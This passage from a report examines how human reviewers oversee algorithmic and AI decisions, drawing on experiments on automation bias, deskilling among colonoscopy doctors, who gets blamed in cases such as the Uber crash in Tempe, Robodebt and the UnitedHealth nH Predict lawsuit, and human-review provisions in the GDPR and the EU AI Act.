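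Reviewers also need to know what counts as a mistake, which was hard in Poland because the formula served a quota as well as people's needs. The decision under review has to make a difference too. If bail changes the behaviour of only one person in 20, better review of bail recommendations will not prevent much crime, although it may spare people unnecessary payments or time in jail.

An override rate cannot establish whether these conditions hold. The Wisconsin judge disagreed with a quarter of the recommendations but was no more accurate than a judge who never saw them. A better measure is how much more often reviewers reject wrong outputs than right ones. Reviewers who reject almost nothing are rubber-stamping, and those who reject right and wrong outputs equally often are doing no better than chance. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally allowed a rough version of this comparison,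 and other agencies could make it deliberately by planting errors.

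## How workers respond to reviewing AI

Staff can use an AI tool willingly but dislike having to check it, or accept that role and still miss errors, so each of these responses needs separate evidence. A manager who looked only at how often Polish job centre clerks accepted the computer's profiles might have concluded that they liked the software. The clearest experiments test whether people choose to use a tool, and most participants were students or people paid to take part online.

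### Control and the willingness to use AI

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are less averse to an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. Participants predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject. They earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

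Participants chose whether to use their own forecasts or a statistical model's. The researchers told them truthfully that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers also varied how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts, first with 288 people in a laboratory and then with 816 online.

| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
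|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

In a study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were almost as willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to ten. A two-percentile change makes little difference when the model is typically off by 17.5, and people given that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. The researchers conclude that people want some control over the forecasts but do not particularly want more of it.

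The groups that could modify the model's forecasts also produced more accurate forecasts, because more of their members used the model instead of their own weaker judgment. In a third experiment, 818 people used the model for one round and then learned how well they had done. Those who could modify its forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round. This is encouraging because people usually become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make errors.

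The two-percentile result is less encouraging for anyone who relies on the reviewer as a safeguard. It suggests that an employer could win over its staff by giving them too little power to correct a serious error. A reviewer with so little authority would not provide meaningful human involvement, even if they were content with it.

### Using control badly

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task to test whether people use such control well. The researchers recruited 292 people in Zurich, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Before each block of five forecasts, participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected recommendations that differed by no more than two percentiles, and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate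 on average.

One group of 108 people had to submit whatever their source recommended. The other 184 saw the recommendation already filled in and could change it as much as they liked. About 40% of the time, this second group got the source they had not chosen, so that the effect of the source could be separated from people's preference for it.

People who could not change anything chose the algorithm 66% of the time, so they showed no sign of algorithm aversion. Those who could make changes chose it 7 percentage points more often. They were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

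However, their forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles when people could change the recommendations and 17.4 when they had to accept them. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so rubber-stamping was not the problem, but they intervened least where the recommendation was most wrong.

| Recommendation | Share that people changed | Average change when they made one |
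|---|---|---|
| Less than 26 percentiles off | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |
| At least 26 percentiles off (about the worst quarter) | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |

Participants were as likely to change the algorithm's recommendations as the other person's, but they changed the algorithm's by slightly less. They also had more confidence in the algorithm (57 out of 100, against 46 for the person), although they knew the two were equally accurate. Sele and Chugunova see the smaller changes as a sign of automation bias. Participants who received recommendations from the source they had chosen were no better at correcting them.

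Sele and Chugunova rightly conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake", but the task made failure likely. Participants saw the same nine facts as the model. A forecast can be 30 percentiles off simply because a student did surprisingly well for someone with that profile, and nothing on the screen would have revealed this. A teacher who knew the student might have noticed. In Amin and colleagues' model, this kind of private knowledge makes a reviewer useful. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova accept that the balance between uptake and accuracy depends on the reviewer's expertise and information, and on the algorithm's reliability.

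The two sets of experiments had opposite results for accuracy because they gave people different alternatives. Dietvorst's participants used their own forecasts if they rejected the model. In Zurich, people who rejected the algorithm got equally good advice from someone else, so persuading more of them to use it could not improve the results.

A rough calculation suggests that control improves accuracy overall if people's own forecasts are more than about one percentile worse than the model's. It assumes that control raises use of the model from 32% to 76%, as in the laboratory, and makes the model's forecasts 0.6 percentiles worse, as in Zurich. The worse forecasts then reduce accuracy by about 0.46 percentiles averaged over everyone, but 44% of people switch from their own forecasts to the model's.

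An employer who can order staff to use the software gets the drawback without this benefit. But staff who are forced to use a system they distrust may find ways around it, as some Polish clerks did.

The Zurich participants still wanted people to supervise algorithms. On a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average rating for how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions was 75, and more than 30% chose 100. They received no feedback on their accuracy during the task, so they could not learn that their interventions had made things worse.

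### Correcting a system and trusting it

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, tested how giving feedback to a system affects how good people think it is. In their first experiment, 107 people checked 90 images in which a supposed AI system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some participants in each group that the system would learn from their answers. In fact, it never changed and was right 80% of the time throughout.

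People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. According to the paper's abstract, correcting errors also lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. The team had found both effects in a 2020 experiment and reused some of its data in this one. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference.

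In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 people from a university computing department checked whether a system had correctly labelled textbook passages as history or computer science. Some could also edit the list of words that the system gave as its reasons. Giving feedback had no detectable effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

Participants' impressions of the system's accuracy changed over time, regardless of the kind of feedback they gave. By the third round, those in the face experiment thought the system had become less accurate, while those in the text experiments thought it had become more accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a missed face is an obvious and memorable error, whereas the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. This may explain the difference, but the text system also gave reasons and the face system did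 not, so the experiments cannot isolate the cause. Either way, reviewers' impressions are a poor guide to how carefully they need to check.

Honeycutt and colleagues also cite research on human teams in which people lost trust when others asked for their input and then ignored it. The same could happen to reviewers who never see their corrections used.

### Workload, blame and pride in judgment

Participants in these feedback experiments typically finished in under half an hour and, unlike people who review AI for a living, did not risk harming their careers by making a mistake.

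In *Beyond the Interface*, Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) analysed 269 statements about AI and other analytical software, drawn from focus groups and interviews with security staff, police and local business owners. Participants wanted software to support their judgment without replacing it. They also wanted to know how a system generates its alerts, but thought designated people should control its settings. Staff may therefore want a say over each output without wanting responsibility for the whole system.

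The more a system could influence serious decisions, the more participants worried about its errors. They were particularly concerned about false alarms because these could have legal consequences. Such tools can also create a lot of checking. In a test of Mafi and colleagues' own video-monitoring system, 11 of 41 alerts were false, and the system missed 10 of 40 real events. For each alert, a worker watches a clip of 5–10 seconds and answers yes or no. One worker's answer helps to retrain the model and removes the clip from everyone else's queue, so colleagues can't catch a mistake.

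Mafi and colleagues argue that frequent false alarms tire reviewers, but they did not measure this. In analysing their interviews, they also counted statements rather than people, so their results cannot show how widely staff held each view.

Some clinicians have similar complaints. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report that some doctors found an AI system's sound alert especially disturbing. They add that the boxes it drew on the screen were less annoying, but that its false markings could still be exhausting.

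Programmers who supervise AI agents describe boredom as much as overload. Mitchell and colleagues quote one person who calls the process "stultifying" and another who says people must "babysit the outputs". They also cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems. People who publish such complaints may not be typical, but their accounts show that someone can value an agent's speed and still dislike supervising it.

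Reviewers who like a tool may also review it badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that were quicker to agree with them. If reviewers have the same preference, an employer who chooses software by staff satisfaction could end up with the tool that least encourages staff to think.

Reviewers may also agree with an AI because they fear blame. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University London. He suggests that experts may find it less risky to go along with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision if they turn out to be wrong. This is an opinion, but it fits the reports about Polish job centre clerks.

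Fear of blame could strongly affect a reviewer's decisions. If a worker expects three times as much trouble for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, the safest course is to override only when at least 75% sure that the AI is wrong. The worker would then accept many outputs they think are probably wrong. If the worker instead expects more trouble for a wrong acceptance, blame can lead them to override outputs they think are probably right.

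Professional pride can make people more willing to disagree with an AI, which may be one reason the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment departed so freely from its advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make predictions. They also describe Einhorn's theory that people expect algorithms to make some errors but believe humans can be perfect. Someone who thinks this way is unlikely to approve an AI's outputs without checking them, but may confidently replace correct ones with wrong ones.

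Training may not be enough to make willing workers good at reviewing AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong AI advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that people who monitor automation lose the skills they need when it fails. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

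Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
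| Three months before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, the detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before the software was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused without it.

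A comparison of two periods cannot establish this, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, said busier and more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they may have changed their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

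The results with AI are also odd. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited in the paper, found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Yet the Polish doctors had a lower detection rate with AI than before they had it, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the doctors had become worse and the AI only partly made up for it. If so, trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI may exaggerate its benefits, because exposure to AI would already have lowered their unaided performance.

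Pedersen and colleagues found no such loss in Norway. Their trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
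| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed detectably from its starting level, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

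The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any temporary loss among the Norwegians could have faded before it was measured. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The trial also relied on doctors' own estimates of polyp size, which can vary.

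If AI did cause the Polish decline, lack of practice probably does not explain it. Bainbridge recommended regular manual work to preserve skill, and these doctors performed almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. Reduced attention is a more likely cause. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms became worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Scheduling more unaided work might therefore do little good on its own.

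Lack of practice may matter more for people who learn a job with AI from the beginning. A caseworker who joins an office after the AI arrives, for example, may never have decided a case without it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these workers may never develop the skills needed to judge the AI's output. The colonoscopy studies cannot show whether this happens, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

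## Who is held responsible when the human check fails

When a reviewed decision goes wrong, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame, whether or not they could have prevented the harm. The organisation behind the system may also be held responsible. In the cases below, this depended more on whether an outside body could demand the organisation's records than on whether a person had checked the decision.

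In a widely used definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, people are accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and perhaps impose consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament or a regulator. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* similarly defines accountability as answerability, with three conditions: people recognise the forum's authority, the forum can interrogate them, and their power has limits.

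A reviewer may be able to meet only part of this definition. A DWP employee who refuses a benefit advance can explain the refusal, but not why the model selected that claimant for checking. The people who set the model's threshold could explain the selection, but a claimant has no obvious way to question them. *Algorithmic accountability in the making* argues that public debate has focused too narrowly on how opaque algorithms are. It says accountability also needs people who must answer, forums they answer to, shared norms and sanctions, and that these are still taking shape for algorithms.

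### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the technology is protected at the person's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. No instrument showed them the water level directly. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble started and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

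Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane. Under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure is treated as the pilot's.

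Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but argues that they received more blame than their share of control justified. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. A handful of famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, and she studied public perceptions of blame, which may differ from what courts decide.

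The opposite worry is that nobody is held responsible when the reviewer is one in name only. The organisation can point to the employee who made the decision, the employee to the software's recommendation, and the vendor to a contract that says its product only gives advice. Both problems arise because the reviewer stands between the person harmed and the people who designed the process. Whether the reviewer takes the blame or nobody does may depend on how visible the reviewer's mistake was.

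### The safety driver in Arizona

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, which made her a human on the loop.

Vasquez had a view of the road and working brakes, but was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious US transport accidents, found in its November 2019 final report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It also found that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and Vasquez got no useful warning.

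Other people's decisions had left Vasquez as the last safeguard. As Elish describes, Uber's software disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would otherwise probably have stopped the car in time. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each vehicle, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether drivers were watching the road. The Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

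Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death for an undisclosed sum.

Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, so blaming her was at least partly fair. But Uber gave her the kind of uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge had warned about in 1983, and had her do it without a colleague or regular supervision. The criminal case dealt only with how she did that job.

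### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of defrauding the childcare-benefit system, or demanded far too much money back for minor mistakes. From 2013 it also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but received no information about why the scores were high.

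An official in that position could ask parents for documents but could not check why the model had flagged them, because nobody had told the official the reason. Reviewers also had to apply a harsh rule under which a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would have issued some of these demands. The model was also not the only source of false accusations, since fraud teams sometimes stopped payments to all the parents who used a particular childcare agency.

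Parents were the first to bear the consequences, often as debts of tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, although Prime Minister Mark Rutte stayed in office after the March election. Prosecutors declined in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation. The state promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each and by 2025 had recognised about 40,000 of them. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, so the money went from one public body to another.

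The blame here went mainly to ministers and the tax authority, so the reviewers did not become a moral crumple zone. This was probably because the injustice emerged slowly, through complaints, journalism and parliamentary questions. In that respect the case resembles the Therac-25 accidents more than the crash in Arizona.

### Robodebt, a scheme without a reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the human check and used simple arithmetic rather than AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the system could spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculate a debt from the result.

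Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost their job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while on benefits, when they had truthfully reported none. A caseworker who looked at the payslips would have seen the problem. Staff had previously checked earnings with employers, but the scheme left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

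The government wrongly took A$721 million from around 400,000 people, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. The New Daily (2026) reported that some of them went without food or took their own lives.

When recipients appealed, a tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department neither challenged those rulings nor changed its method. A class action achieved more. In 2021 the government agreed to a A$112 million settlement and to court declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, then uncovered more about what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement.

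The Federal Court approved a new robodebt settlement on June 23, 2026, under which the government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. With costs, the settlement totals A$548.5 million. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which taxpayers will bear.

Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. They were five bureaucrats and former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. NACC (2026), published on March 11, found that two of the bureaucrats had engaged in serious corrupt conduct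 and that the other four people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that one of the two, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The other, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. NACC referred neither to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

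Robodebt led to a fairly full explanation and a large payment, but no criminal punishment. Powers that force officials to answer questions can also make it harder to convict them. The scheme is evidence that a state can be made to pay even without a reviewer in each case, although the payment came only after years and a great deal of harm. Restoring the human check would have helped mainly by preventing many of the false debts.

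### Nursing-home care and a promise of physicians

A US lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group may determine what happens when a company promises human decisions but allegedly relies on software. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care by comparing them with a database of past cases.

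The case is named after Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer stopped paying for Lokken's rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, so his account is not neutral.

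The central dispute is over what the company's reviewers could see and change. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment. UnitedHealth denies this, and a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool does not make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

Even if a physician signed every refusal, staff may have had little freedom to disagree with the software. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers wanted clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, staff could have extended one stay by shortening another, but would still have had little room to conclude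 that the projections were generally too short. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals, but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials untested. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. The figures still suggest that appeals corrected very few mistakes. Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers had to reverse roughly one denial in ten.

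In February 2025, the judge dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, rest on the insurer's own documents, which told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court can therefore examine whether those staff made the decisions. A vague assurance that a human was in the loop might have given the plaintiffs less evidence for their claims.

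To answer that question, the plaintiffs need internal records. In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), a magistrate judge required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what the tool was for and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce documents from its internal AI Review Board, as well as performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how long care should last. It can withhold the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The order also cites a US Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict.

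No court has yet decided whether the software replaced physicians. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, UnitedHealth Group called the allegation false and noted that no witness to the facts had yet given a deposition. The court had not yet considered whether the case could proceed on behalf of all affected members. On September 1, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a new defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. So far, the patients and their families have borne the cost of the disputed refusals.

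### How observers share out blame

Experiments suggest that the public does not always blame the human more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about invented crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, with one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less.

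The Arizona crash was of this second kind, because the software failed to identify Herzberg, and then Vasquez failed to intervene. A human on the loop is usually in the same position, since a machine's error normally causes harm only if the person misses it. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggested that national safety rules might work better. Their participants read only short descriptions, whereas jurors in a real trial would hear lawyers and expert witnesses explain the machine's part in the crash.

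In a similar experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked potential jurors to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer (*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*). The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
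| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The same, but half of the AI's alerts are known to be false | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists who overrode a correct alert were judged more harshly than those who had no AI. Those who agreed with an AI that was also wrong had little or no protection from blame. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to act on alerts that are probably false, which could lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies. This supports Tucker's suggestion that experts may defer to AI out of fear of blame, at least when the AI raises an alert.

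In the brain-bleed case, information about false alerts removed the whole penalty for having disagreed with the AI. In the cancer case, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that records how often its software raises false alerts could therefore help a radiologist explain why dismissing an alert was reasonable.

How people assign responsibility also depends on what the AI advised. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge physicians who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the physician's risk of liability. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, did not protect the physician in the same way. Jurors may therefore be fairly open to physicians using AI.

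*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) found that citizens held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. They assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. An agency might therefore be blamed less if it buys its software. That could weaken accountability, because citizens have no contract with the vendor and usually cannot vote it out.

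### Which records make responsibility clearer

Having a human reviewer makes responsibility clearer only if the reviewer had real control over the decision and there is evidence of how they used it. A caseworker who had an hour to read a payslip and the power to pay the claim, but ignored the payslip, should answer for the result. If the caseworker had a minute, an unexplained score and a target to meet, naming them as the decision-maker only shifts responsibility away from the managers who set those conditions.

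Different records help to distinguish the two situations.

| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| What was on the screen, and for how long | Whether the reviewer could have examined the case |
| The reviewer's reasons | Whether they weighed the evidence or repeated the score |
| Override rates, with results from appeals and test cases | Whether reviewers reject wrong outputs more often than right ones |
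| Targets, pay and discipline | Whether staff were free to disagree |
| Design choices, known error rates and warnings | Who knew about the risk and accepted it |

In an extreme case, timing alone can show that a reviewer did not consider each claim. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that a system at Cigna, another insurer, let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. If the logs confirmed that rate, the company could hardly argue that a doctor had considered each patient. A longer time would prove less, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

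Written reasons are also easy to fake, especially if software drafts them. They are more useful if the reviewer must name the document that supports the decision, because someone else can then check it. An override rate alone is weak evidence, as the Wisconsin bail trial showed, but it is more informative when considered alongside staff targets. If overrides are rare in an office that disciplines people for departing from the software, that suggests the managers are making the decisions.

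Records that cover only the reviewer can make a moral crumple zone worse. Elish describes how television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down within days of the Arizona crash. The preliminary report on the software failures came out two months later, after much of the coverage had focused on the driver. Organisations that log every click by their staff should keep equally good records of who chose the software, set its thresholds and received complaints about it.

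Someone outside the organisation must also be able to obtain the records. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, a senior official misled the office, and the scheme continued for more than two years. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs have a court order for records that patients could not have obtained by asking. They will not get the source code, but they may not need it, because instructions to staff are better evidence of whether a physician was free to disagree.

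## How countries have written human review into law

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to be available or involved, and some describe what that person must be able to do. None of the laws in the table below clearly requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors.

Laws requiring human review take three forms, each of which would protect a rejected loan applicant differently. Some give the applicant a right to request human review, which helps only if the applicant knows that software refused the loan and makes the request. Others require systems to be designed for human oversight. The lender's staff must then be able to understand and reverse the refusal, but this does not ensure that anyone reviews it. A third kind bans decisions made by software alone. This puts a person into every case, though the lender may be able to comply by having an employee approve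 whatever the software recommends.

### The European Union

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

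Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank that puts an employee between the software and the customer can argue that the article does not apply. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this argument on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and the agency gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

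The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have faced a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that had officially made no decision. The Court did not say how much influence counts as strong. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but that alone does not show that the lender's staff followed the scores without reviewing them.

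The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies earlier in the process. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises what reviewers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override an output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

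Together, the two articles cover most of what makes human involvement meaningful, but neither guarantees reviewers enough time. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may also have little effect. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a biased AI influenced professionals despite a warning about discrimination.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

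None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2, 2026, but a week before that date the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties without changing the wording of Article 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it is August 2, 2028. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements, and compliance that was proving more burdensome than expected.

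The same amendment weakened a duty, already in force, to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The stricter requirement to use trained and competent reviewers for high-risk systems has been postponed.

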